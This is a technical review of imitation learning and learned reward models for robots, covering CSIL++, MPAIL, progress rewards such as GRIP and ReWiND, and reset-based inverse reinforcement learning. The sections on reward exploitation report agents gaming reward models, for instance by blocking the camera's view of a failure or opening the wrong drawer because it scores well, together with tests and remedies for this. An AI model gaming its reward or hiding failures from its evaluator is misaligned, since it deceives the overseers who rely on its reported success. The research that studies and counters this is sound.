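The abstract reports at least 90% success on five of the six tasks, but the detailed results support only four, since CSIL++ reached 80% on Mug Cleanup. The largest gain was on Threading, a precise insertion task, where success rose from 14% to 92%. CSIL++ made little progress on Nut Assembly, which takes many steps, but it was the only practising method that did not fall below pi-0.5.

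The other four methods learned from sparse task rewards. ResFiT, Policy Decorator and the reinforcement-learning part of PLD all train a correction to a frozen model. PLD got worse immediately on every task, and on Hammer Cleanup it needed about 300,000 steps to regain pi-0.5's level. Policy Decorator's success rate on the same task fell from near-perfect to roughly 10% within 50,000 steps.

ResFiT was the strongest of the four. It got worse at first on every task except Coffee and Hammer Cleanup, but recovered on Square and ended ahead of CSIL++ on Mug Cleanup. Its results on Threading varied widely between runs, with a median of 0% and an upper quartile of 96%.

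ResFiT's original tests show that a sparse reward can greatly improve a useful starting policy. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands, giving it a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Its success rate at picking up a woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, about 15 minutes of robot time. Its success rate at passing a package between its hands rose from 23% to 64% after 76 minutes.

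XQC is the closest comparison to CSIL++, since both had the same type of policy, the same cloning and the same initial data. But XQC lacked both the coherent reward and the penalty for departing from the clone, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Palenicek and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty accounts for much of CSIL++'s advantage, since removing only the penalty caused a similar collapse on several tasks.

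Scherer and colleagues also tested whether more demonstrations would work as well as practice. For each of five tasks, they trained pi-0.5 on 2,000 demonstrations, ten times as many as before. Its success rate rose to 54% on Nut Assembly, twice what CSIL++ reached, but fell to 2% on Threading. CSIL++ did better on Coffee and Mug Cleanup, and both had a median of 100% on Hammer Cleanup.

A real robot had to push a cube along a marked track with a rounded tool, from which the cube easily slips. CSIL++ reached a near-perfect success rate within 50,000 steps, about 28 minutes of interaction. pi-0.5, given 50,000 additional steps of expert demonstrations instead, succeeded about half the time.

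### Weak clones and bad habits

CSIL's reward can only be as informative as the clone it comes from. With fewer demonstrations, the clone's preferences are less reliable and cover a smaller region. Watson and colleagues solved some control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone could not perform them itself. But when a clone trained on plenty of demonstrations failed to fit the square nut from images, CSIL failed too. They had no test to predict when a clone is good enough.

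A good clone also preserves the expert's faults. If a human operator hesitates before each grasp, the clone gives hesitation a high probability, so the agent gets more reward for hesitating than for moving on. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that their method reinforces such habits. A reward for success avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the robot reaches the goal.

### Small deviations only

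None of these robot tests deliberately started the agent far from the demonstrations. The objects' positions varied within each task's usual range, and the errors were small. On Threading, pi-0.5 failed mainly because its path varied too much just before the insertion, and CSIL++ learned to line up properly. In the pushing task, the robot had to correct the cube's position when it slid to one side. In such cases, value only has to propagate back a few steps from familiar states.

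Averaging the two policies' commands would also be an obstacle in states farther from the demonstrations. Each command lies between −1 and 1, and pi-0.5's command always makes up half of the average. If pi-0.5 commands 1 in an unseen state where the right command is −1, the small policy can only bring the average down to 0. That can stop the robot from moving the wrong way, but the small policy can't reverse the robot's direction until pi-0.5 changes its command.

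## Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning: planning on the learned reward from distant starts

Most of the agents described so far use a policy network to choose actions. Training fixes the network's response to each state, and in a state unlike any seen in training that response may be useless, even if the learned reward there is informative. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, replace the policy network with planning. Their agent, MPAIL, chooses each action by simulating many short drives and scoring them with a learned reward. They also tested it from starts tens of metres outside the demonstrated region.

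### How MPAIL chooses an action

MPAIL needs only the states in the demonstrations, not the expert's actions. Its discriminator therefore classifies pairs of successive states, and the reward is the discriminator's log-odds, as in DSAC. A second network, V(s), estimates the return from state s onwards and is trained on the rewards the agent actually collects.

The planner is *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). At every step it works as follows:

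1. It draws 512 random action sequences, each ten steps long, around the plan left over from the previous step.
2. A model of the vehicle predicts the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. Each sequence gets a score R, the sum of its ten predicted rewards plus V at the last predicted state.
4. The planner averages the sequences, giving each a weight proportional to exp(R/λ), and draws new sequences around the average.
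5. After five such rounds, the agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again from wherever it ends up.

The temperature λ starts at 1 and falls during training. If one plan scores 0.01 more than another, it gets 1% more weight at λ = 1 and 2.7 times the other's weight at λ = 0.01. A low-temperature planner can therefore follow a reward slope too shallow to affect a soft agent whose temperature stays at 1.

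The weights depend only on the differences between plans' scores. Every plan has ten steps, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the weights unchanged. The planner itself therefore creates no incentive to end an episode early when all nearby rewards are negative, although V can still introduce one if it has learned from episodes that ended early in practice.

Han and colleagues argue that this design requires the reward, rather than the policy, to generalise. A policy network has to output the right steering angle in every unseen state, and that angle changes completely if the car turns round. A planner only needs plans that lead back to the demonstrations to score higher than plans that don't. One smooth slope in the reward or in V can produce that ranking across thousands of states that each need a different steering angle.

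They also try to prove that MPAIL has the same goal as GAIL, which is to match the expert's occupancy. One step of the proof assumes that the part of the score an agent collects before it settles into its long-run behaviour is constant. That part is bounded, but it depends on what the agent does, and for a car that starts far away it includes the whole journey back.

Planning can also make training less stable, because a planner responds immediately to each new version of the discriminator, whereas some policy learners limit how far the policy can move in one update. In simulation, Han and colleagues therefore update V three times for every update of the discriminator. Random sampling also works poorly when there are many controls. For the four-legged Ant, a ten-step plan consists of 80 numbers, and MPAIL learned only a slow walk.

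### From one metre to forty

The distant-start test used a simulated car whose goal is the point (10, 10), in metres. Its state consists of twelve numbers for position, orientation and velocities, and its actions set a target speed and a steering angle. Han and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and gave the imitators the states from four of its drives. The imitators started within about a metre of the origin in training, but anywhere in a 40 by 40 metre square around it in the test, where they faced a random direction and drove for 100 steps of 0.1 seconds.

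The planner searched at most 3 metres ahead, while the goal could be 42 metres away. From most of the square, none of its candidate plans could reach a demonstrated state. MPAIL still handled significantly more of these starts than GAIL. Some of GAIL's cars started close to the expert's route and never left, often just because they started facing away from the goal. A policy cloned from the expert's actions succeeded in some places and failed in others with no visible pattern.

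The test somewhat understates how far MPAIL can reach. If ten steps cover at most 3 metres, 100 steps cover at most 30 metres, and about an eighth of the square lies farther than that from the goal. A car that started there could not have reached the goal in 100 steps, however well it drove.

The comparison with GAIL changes several things at once, because GAIL learned from the reward log D instead of the log-odds, acted through a policy network, and had no model of the car. AIRL uses MPAIL's reward formula and would have been a closer match, but it failed to learn the task even from the usual starts. MPAIL used a *kinematic bicycle model*, a simplified description of a car that ignores slipping and suspension. This model applies equally well at every position, so MPAIL could predict the effect of steering at the far corner of the square without having to learn it.

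To remove this advantage, Han and colleagues tested a version that learns its model during practice and so has no more information than GAIL. It still clearly outperformed the policy networks. From distant starts it took longer and less direct routes, probably because the learned model was unreliable there. After 100 steps, most of its cars that were still far from the goal were pointing towards it and approaching slowly.

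### One lap with a real car

Han and colleagues also recorded a single 12-second drive by a small radio-controlled car. The recording contained noisy positions and speeds but no actions. They trained each method in simulation and then ran it on the real car without further training. The table gives the distance from the expert's path over each method's best five laps. The expert drove at 1.0 metres per second.

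| Method | Mean error | Largest error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward with a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

In the middle row, the MPPI planner replaces GAIL's policy but uses the reward that GAIL learned. This cut the mean error by a third, so the reward contained information that the policy did not use. The reward that MPAIL learned together with its planner halved the remaining error, so including the planner in training reduced the error about as much as using one at deployment.

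On the real recording, the learned costs varied only between −0.022 and −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 in simulation. A planner at a low temperature can use differences that small, but errors of the same size will affect its plans just as much. The experiment measured how closely each car kept to the recorded path, not whether it could find the path from far away.

### The value network points the way back

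Han and colleagues' own experiment shows that the claim that the reward generalises needs correction. They trained MPAIL on the navigation task with either V or the reward terms removed from the score. Without V, many cars that started facing the wrong way drove randomly and never returned to the expert's route. They could get back only if a randomly drawn plan happened to reach the route, which became less likely as the discriminator grew more accurate. Without the reward terms, the agent improved quickly but was very unstable.

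Han and colleagues conclude that the discriminator keeps the agent inside the demonstrated region and that the value function V guides it there from other states. This agrees with the analysis of the ideal discriminator, whose reward is constant across states that only the agent visits. MPAIL therefore still depends on value spreading outward from the demonstrations.

Cars may have wandered 20 or 30 metres from the data during training, since ten seconds is long enough to drive 30 metres. That would explain how V can be informative there. Another possible explanation is extrapolation. V is a small network of *ReLU* units, which output either zero or a linear function of their input, so the whole network becomes linear far enough from the training data in any direction. If V rises steadily from the origin to the goal, it may keep the same slope behind the origin, which is all the planner needs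 on open ground. The slope of a correctly discounted value would shrink with distance.

The planner gives V even more influence by multiplying later costs by 1.01 per step instead of the usual 0.99, which makes V count for about 22% more relative to the first step. This extra weight may be why Han and colleagues found that MPAIL never learned the navigation task with a factor below 1. They say the reason is that discounting works differently for costs and rewards, but a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so multiplying by 0.99 affects both in the same way.

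A longer planning horizon could in principle replace V, but predictions get worse the further ahead they go. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, using MPAIL2, a successor to MPAIL that plans from camera images. On a real robot arm pushing a block, the error in predicted reward was 7% of the reward's normal spread one step ahead and 43% seven steps ahead.

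MPAIL2 has a policy network as well as a planner, so Han and colleagues could compare the two within the same trained agents, using the same reward, value and model. They ran the agents on a simulated pushing task with the planner on and off. After 100 rounds of training, the planner succeeded 48% of the time and the policy 22%. After 200 rounds, the planner was still ahead, 70% to 36%, but after 500 the policy was ahead, 63% to 34%. While the reward is still changing quickly, the policy lags behind it and planning makes up for the delay. Once the reward settles, the policy catches up and the planner's search becomes the weaker part.

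Planning also helped on the real arm. MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes, and its best versions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 16% without the planner. But the objects always started within a small area of the table, so these results do not cover distant starts.

### Testing the reward by itself

The most direct test of a learned reward is to add it up along good routes back, without using a planner, and compare each total with the total for standing still or driving away from the same start. A second expert, trained on the true reward from starts all over the square, could provide the routes. If returning does not earn a higher total, any success from that start must come from V's extrapolation or from luck.

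A second experiment would adapt the test suggested for DSAC, which compares the log-odds with SQIL's constants from increasingly distant starts. It would add a third agent that uses the true reward. Each agent would train a new V on the same stored transitions and plan with the exact simulator, so model errors could not affect the result. The performance gap between the agents using the learned and true rewards would show how much information the learned reward lacks. Comparing the log-odds planner with a policy network trained on the same fixed log-odds would then measure what planning contributes.

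### Two rewards that fit one recording

Even a planner with a perfect model can only be as good as its reward, and the recordings do not determine the reward. Consider a row of numbered squares. The expert starts on square 0, walks right to square 3 and stays there. Two possible rewards are:

- reward A pays 1 for each step spent on square 3 and nothing elsewhere
- reward B pays the same on square 3, and also pays 1.2 for each step spent on square 8

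At γ = 0.9, staying on square 3 forever is worth 10 under either reward. Under B, leaving for square 8 is worth 8.1, because the journey takes five steps. From square 0, stopping at square 3 is worth 7.3 and continuing to square 8, 5.9. The expert's behaviour is therefore optimal under both rewards, and no number of recordings from square 0 could distinguish them.

Under A, an agent on square 6 should go left to square 3, which is worth 7.3. Under B that route is still worth 7.3, but going right to square 8 is worth 9.7. A planner would therefore return to the demonstrated region under A and move away from it under B.

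*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning methods as different principles for choosing one reward among all those that fit. Another option is to collect recordings in an environment that responds differently to the same actions. If stepping right from square 3 now led straight to square 8, an expert with reward A would still stop at square 3, but an expert with reward B would move on, since 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 is more than 10. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that recordings from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and proposes a way to select environments that minimizes the number of expert demonstrations needed.

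### Averaging over every reward that fits

Often, demonstrations can be recorded in only one environment. For that case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the policy that loses the least on average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Many existing methods instead pick any reward that fits, which is optimistic. Others prepare for the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute.

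An average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours policies that are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values of states and the differences in value between actions, rather than the rewards. They prove that every deterministic policy then gets the same weight in the recorded environment.

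The average policy turns out to be easy to find. A policy's return under the average of two rewards is the average of its returns under each. The policy that does best on average is therefore the one that is optimal for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid*. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and there are A actions, they estimate the centroid, up to scaling, as:

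- 1 for the expert's action in a recorded state
- 0 for any other action in a recorded state
- 1/A for every action in an unseen state

The last value is what one would expect if each action were equally likely to be right. It also makes the reward the same in every unseen state. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, with four actions, a state d steps from the demonstrated region has a value of 25 + 75 × 0.99^d. Moving one step closer adds three quarters of what it adds under SQIL's constants, or about 0.005 at 500 steps.

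For an expert who acts partly at random, the centroid is log π(a | s), the same reward that CoPT-AIL starts from. In unseen states, the corresponding estimate is the lowest value the designer allows, whatever the action. The assumptions about the expert change the level of the reward in these states, but it is flat either way, because averaging over every reward consistent with the recordings removes any slope that could guide the agent.

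Recovering the centroid exactly can take little data. If the expert visits 20 states, each in at least 10% of its episodes, 60 sufficiently long recordings are enough with 95% probability. But the method works only for small, finite problems, and its reward depends on the recorded actions. In a simulated grid where every arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the recorded states, even though those actions now led elsewhere.

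### Mazes with new starts

Standard benchmarks are poor tests of this because their starting states hardly vary. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) showed how little an agent needs to learn to do well on them. In MountainCar, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, they replayed one recorded sequence of actions in 100 new episodes without looking at the state. It averaged −104.9, above the −110 needed to count as solving the task. On Hopper, copying the expert's action from the recorded state nearest to the current one scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert. Good results on Hopper from the usual starts, including many of those in earlier sections, are therefore weak evidence that an agent can recover from unfamiliar states.

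Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a maze benchmark that lets them change the walls, start and goal separately. They tested six methods with images as input. Two of these, BCO and IUPE, are given only the expert's states and have to infer its actions. The table gives success rates in 5-by-5 mazes.

| Condition | Behavioural cloning | DAgger | GAIL | BCO | SQIL | IUPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
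| Training mazes | 37% | 57% | 61% | 70% | 4% | 75% |
| New walls | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| New start | 40% | 62% | 68% | 73% | 9% | 80% |
| New start and new goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every method did slightly better from a new start than in training, probably because of the mazes rather than the methods. The recorded start is in the corner opposite the goal, so most other starts are closer to the goal, and some lie on the recorded route. The test changes where the agent starts without placing it far from the demonstrations.

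No method succeeded when both the start and the goal were new. This problem differs from finding the way back, because returning to the recorded route helps little if it leads to the wrong place. In smaller mazes, SQIL did best in this condition, with 31% in 3 by 3 mazes and 21% in 4 by 4 mazes. In the largest mazes, SQIL failed even in training, as GAIL did on the racing images, so its score there is weak evidence about constant rewards.

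Weak image processing and short training also explain part of the failure with new walls. When Gavenski and Rodrigues gave behavioural cloning a larger image network and ten times as much training, its success rate rose from 2% to 53%.

None of the six methods tested on Labyrinth plans with a learned reward, so MPAIL's approach has not been tested there. The rules of movement are simple enough to give the planner an exact model, but the test would be demanding because walls separate adjacent squares. A value network that had learned only to assign higher values in the direction of the goal would send the agent into a wall.

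## Progress rewards: scoring unseen states by how near the task is to completion

The rewards in the earlier sections mostly measure how closely the agent resembles the expert, so an unseen state gets at most about the same reward as a demonstrated one. A *progress reward* scores each state by how near the task is to completion, so an unseen state can get a higher reward than a demonstrated one if it is closer to the goal. An agent that has left the recorded route may do best to head straight for the goal, and may end up doing the task better than the expert.

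This matters most when the recordings are slow for reasons that don't apply to the robot. A person controlling a robot arm with a joystick may have to move it along one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all of them at once. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents LfCD-GRIP, or GRIP for short, a method for such cases.

### Labels for states between two known ones

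GRIP builds on a progress reward from 2021. Both methods train a network f(s) to score states, using the states in the demonstrations but not the expert's actions. A recorded state with n steps left before the goal gets the label δⁿ, where δ is a number such as 0.95. The agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s).

The older method gives the label 0 to every state the agent visits. An agent that leaves the recorded route therefore loses its whole score at once, even if it has found a shorter way. GRIP replaces some of these zeros:

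1. It runs the network several times on each state the agent visited, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the outputs vary no more than they do on the most uncertain expert state, the state counts as reliable.
2. It searches each of the agent's attempts for stretches that begin and end in a reliable state.
3. It converts the scores at the two ends into steps remaining, spaces the states in between evenly, and converts the results back into scores.
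4. It leaves the label at 0 for all the agent's other states.

For example, suppose the expert can move only horizontally and vertically on a grid, while the robot can also move diagonally. From square A, the recorded route goes four squares right to a corner and then six squares down to the goal. The robot instead makes four diagonal moves and rejoins the route at square B. A has 10 steps left and B has 2, so the three unseen squares between them are assigned 8, 6 and 4. At δ = 0.95, their scores are 0.66, 0.74 and 0.81. The last of these is higher than the score of the corner, which the expert visited and which scores 0.74 with 6 recorded steps left.

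The new labels also change which route is best:

| Route from A to the goal | Steps | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded route | 10 | 0.382 |
| Shortcut, with the unseen squares at 0 | 6 | 0.370 |
| Shortcut, with interpolated scores | 6 | 0.392 |

If unseen states score zero, the first diagonal move lowers the agent's score by 0.60, and the agent regains it only at B. Because later rewards are discounted, this delay cancels the benefit of the shorter route.

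The reward resembles a shaping term without the discount factor γ. Omitting γ removes the termination bias found in other methods. Ending an episode in a state is worth the same as staying there forever, so an agent gains nothing by ending the episode early in a low-scoring state or by putting off reaching a goal with the highest score.

Interpolation can still produce wrong labels. The first diagonal square is only five moves from the goal, but its label is calculated for eight, so it is too low. Labels can also be too high. If the agent wanders ten steps away from A and ten steps back, both ends of the loop have 10 steps remaining, so every state on it scores 0.60, although the farthest is 20 steps from the goal and should score 0.36. To limit such errors early in training, GRIP at first replaces all interpolated labels with 0, then gradually uses more of them. Without this step, the agent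 failed to learn a simulated picking task.

A distant start is harder for GRIP than a shortcut. In the corridor from the earlier examples, an agent that starts far from the demonstrations passes no reliable state before it reaches the demonstrated region, so every state on the way there gets the label 0. The reward there is as flat as SQIL's. This may change once the network learns to give the start the same low score every time, because the start could then pass the reliability test and serve as one end of an interpolated stretch. Even with correct labels, the score would change less per step farther from the goal. At δ = 0.95, an agent 100 steps from the goal adds only 0.0003 to its score by moving one step closer.

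### Simulated tasks and the WidowX arm

Li and colleagues compared GRIP with behavioural cloning, GAIL, GAIfO (a version of GAIL that uses only states), and SSRR (which learns a reward from demonstrations degraded by noise). They also tested the older progress reward, with and without the random switching-off that GRIP uses.

In a grid world much like the example above, the single recording took 32 steps, and the shortest route with diagonal moves took 24. GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, while every other method averaged more than 32. But GRIP's average rose to 33.5 when Li and colleagues pretrained the progress network for ten rounds instead of two.

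In a larger maze, the expert could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration and needed 264 steps on average. GRIP averaged about 101 steps and the older progress reward 112, so most of the improvement over the expert came from rewarding progress, and interpolation reduced the steps by about another 10%. The 800 recordings probably covered much of the maze, which would have left little for interpolation to fill in. Adding a per-step penalty to the older reward lowered its average to 111 at best.

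GRIP reached the goal in every test episode in this maze, compared with 69% for GAIL, 51% for GAIfO and 12% for behavioural cloning. Li and colleagues count a failed episode as having the maximum length, so the other methods' long average episode lengths partly reflect failures rather than slow driving. GRIP also produced the shortest episodes on two simulated tasks with restricted demonstrations, in which an arm had to pick up or push an object.

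For the robot experiment, people recorded 550 demonstrations in a simulator, using a game controller that moved a WidowX arm along one axis at a time. The arm had to grasp a cube from one of three fixed positions and lift it. Li and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm. The cloned policy took 100 seconds and GRIP's took 12, making it about eight times as fast, although the abstract gives the factor as ten. The other methods, including the older progress reward, had already failed to learn the task in simulation, so interpolation mattered much more here than in the maze.

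None of these experiments deliberately started the agent outside the demonstrated region. Li and colleagues suggest that interpolation could help whenever demonstrations cover only part of the state space, but they tested it only with constrained experts. The method also requires a task with a definite goal state.

### Rewards learned from ranked demonstrations

An earlier way to surpass the expert was to learn what makes one demonstration better than another. T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total, and relies on that reward to extrapolate beyond the best one. On simulated HalfCheetah and Hopper robots, its agents did significantly better than the demonstrations. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked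 Demonstrations* (2019), produces the ranking automatically by adding increasing noise to a cloned policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that more noise may not always mean worse behaviour in complex tasks. It also argues that both methods stop updating the reward before practice begins, so the agent can still meet states that the demonstrations don't contain.

### Reading progress from video and language

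GRIP learns one reward for one task. Other researchers train general models that take a video of a robot and an instruction such as "close the door", and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Such a model may estimate progress correctly in a state that no demonstration of the task contains, because its training data included similar states from other tasks.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about five demonstrations for each of about 20 tasks, plus a large public collection of robot recordings. Frame t of a successful video with T frames gets the label t/T, and a video paired with the wrong instruction gets 0. The labels for a successful video rise by the same amount at every step, so their slope, unlike GRIP's, does not shrink with distance from the goal.

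A model trained only on successes could learn to always predict rising scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore play some videos forwards to a random point and then backwards, with labels that fall during the reversed part. If a robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed part looks as though the robot dropped it.

ReWiND tested this defence on 17 simulated tasks absent from training, using failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by learning agents. The correlation between the model's ranking of these attempts and the correct ranking was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Agents that practised with the ReWiND reward on eight new simulated tasks reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice that of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. One task was in a cluttered scene and another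 required new movements.

ReWiND still needed a person to signal success, which ended the attempt and earned a bonus. ReWiND rewards the agent at every step with the progress score itself, not the change in it, so without the bonus an agent could earn more by staying just short of the goal than by finishing.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses real failures. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame, but it is easy to rank a successful attempt above a failed one. The model learns from both progress labels and these comparisons, using more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and human demonstrators.

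The test set for Robometer was 976 new recordings from three institutions, including some of robots that did not appear in its training data. The table shows two measures, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One is how closely the scores rise with time in successful videos, and the other is how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training | Rise with time | Ranking of attempts |
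|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons between attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changes, while the second doubles. A reward model can therefore look excellent on successful demonstrations but still be poor at scoring the off-course states a learning agent visits.

This weakness remains common. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including attempts that achieved a condition and later lost it. The best final scores were good enough to select and filter whole attempts. But the moment-by-moment scores, which an agent depends on if it needs direction at every step, followed the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. No evaluator signalled when the camera had missed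 the decisive view.

Robometer's reward was nevertheless good enough to improve a real robot. Under 45 minutes of practice with it raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85%. The same training with RoboReward, another general reward model, reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

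### High scores for the wrong states

Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, so the agent is drawn to unseen states whose scores are wrongly high. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent practised a nut assembly task using rewards from a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text as input). The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

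Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on 40 unfamiliar tasks in *SOLE-R1*. Each agent started with random actions and received only a model's progress estimates as its reward. Their model, SOLE-R1, describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Agents trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for agents trained with GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025.

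Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. In 42% of the attempts reviewed for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini-3-Pro and 9% for SOLE-R1, the main error was that the model reported a success that the video contradicted. Agents had learned to exploit such errors, for instance by blocking the camera's view of a failure.

SOLE-R1's main defence against reward exploitation is training on bad behaviour. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into expert recordings, sometimes followed by a return to the expert's path. When they removed these altered recordings and kept only reversed expert videos, agents exploited the reward substantially more often. Reversed videos therefore seem to be a useful but incomplete substitute for real failures.

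Lowering the scores of doubtful states makes them harder to exploit, but it can bring back the zero-reward plateau. When agents failed with SOLE-R1, the predicted reward was usually low and flat, or too noisy to guide them. The model often missed brief events, such as the moment the gripper first touched an object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

An agent can also exploit a reward while its success rate is rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. They then tested the trained policies on a real arm.

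| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer's success estimate | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

In a test before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures in the test made little progress and were easy to recognise.

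Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training penalises departures from the starting policy. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is an attempt's reward, this policy multiplies the attempt's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. At first, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if successful attempts earn more.

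On the drawer task, the average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its type, then at β = 0.5 the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The share of low-scoring failures would shrink, much as it did in the experiment.

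This suggests a test before training, in which the designer runs the starting policy, labels the failures, and checks whether any harmful type scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The test was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one version of a stacking task, the test predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and training with Robometer raised the rate of this error from 20% to 69%. In two other versions, where the test predicted no increase, the rate fell to zero.

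Some obvious remedies did not work. Gentler training only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved also cancelled it for many successful attempts, because the robot often nudged other drawers on its way.

The successful remedy scores each attempt on altered images. After an attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, that drawer now appears in its original position, and the average score for these attempts falls from 0.61 to 0.19. On the stacking task, the remedy eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

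The remedy requires training in a simulator. With a physical robot, the designer can still run the test before training, but a person has to watch and label the starting policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts per study.

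## Starting the learner inside the demonstrated region

A reward can guide an agent only once the agent has come across it. The designer can therefore leave the imitation reward unchanged and change what the agent experiences, either by starting some episodes in demonstrated states or by giving the agent a bonus for exploring.

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

In the corridor, an agent can undo a wrong step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a harder example, a tree in which the agent chooses among |A| actions at each of T steps and can never go back. Every sequence of actions ends at a different leaf, so there are |A|^T leaves, and only one gives a reward. The expert reaches it by always taking the leftmost branch.

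A tree with two actions per step has 1,024 leaves after 10 steps, about a million after 20, and about 10¹⁵ after 50. With four actions, it has about 10¹² after 20 steps. Reaching an empty leaf gives the agent no information about where the reward is, so it can only try the next one. Swamy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, standard inverse reinforcement learning needs a number of interactions proportional to |A|^T to get within half of the best possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. The demonstrations contain the right path, but these methods use them only to construct the reward, so the agent has to search for that reward from the root.

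Rewarding the learner along more of the expert's path doesn't necessarily help. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a reward that is high all along that path and low everywhere else. A standard learner still has to try the other paths to find out that their rewards are low. A greedy learner might settle on the expert's path sooner, but it couldn't be sure that the other paths were worse.

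### Working backwards from the end

A *reset* places the agent in a chosen state at the start of an episode. In the tree with two actions and 20 steps, the designer can first put the agent in the expert's last state before the leaf. The agent tries both actions and learns which one earns the reward. It then starts one step earlier, tries both actions there, and finishes each trial with the action it has already learned. After 20 such stages, it has learned the whole path in 40 trials, instead of up to about a million.

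Swamy and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. One learns a separate policy for each time step, from the last to the first. The other learns a single policy. It picks a random time, puts the agent in a state that the expert visited at that time, has it take a random action, and lets the current policy finish the episode. For both, the number of interactions needed per round of training is at most of the order of

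log(|Π||F| / δ) × T³|A|² / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies the agent can choose from, |F| is the number of candidate rewards, ε is the permitted training error and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Apart from the logarithm, doubling T multiplies this bound by eight, whereas it squares the number of leaves. The advantage appears only in long tasks. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the second factor is 3.2 million at 20 steps, more than the number of leaves, but at 50 steps it is 50 million against 10¹⁵.

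The faster search can be less accurate. If the average training error is ε̄, the agent's return over T steps can fall short of the expert's by as much as ε̄T², the same quadratic growth as in behavioural cloning. Suppose an agent errs on the first of 100 steps with probability 0.1, and if it errs, it never recovers and loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps. Training spreads its starts evenly over all 100 steps, and the agent makes no mistakes when started from the other 99, so the average error is only 0.001. The expected loss is still 10 points, or 0.001 × 100².

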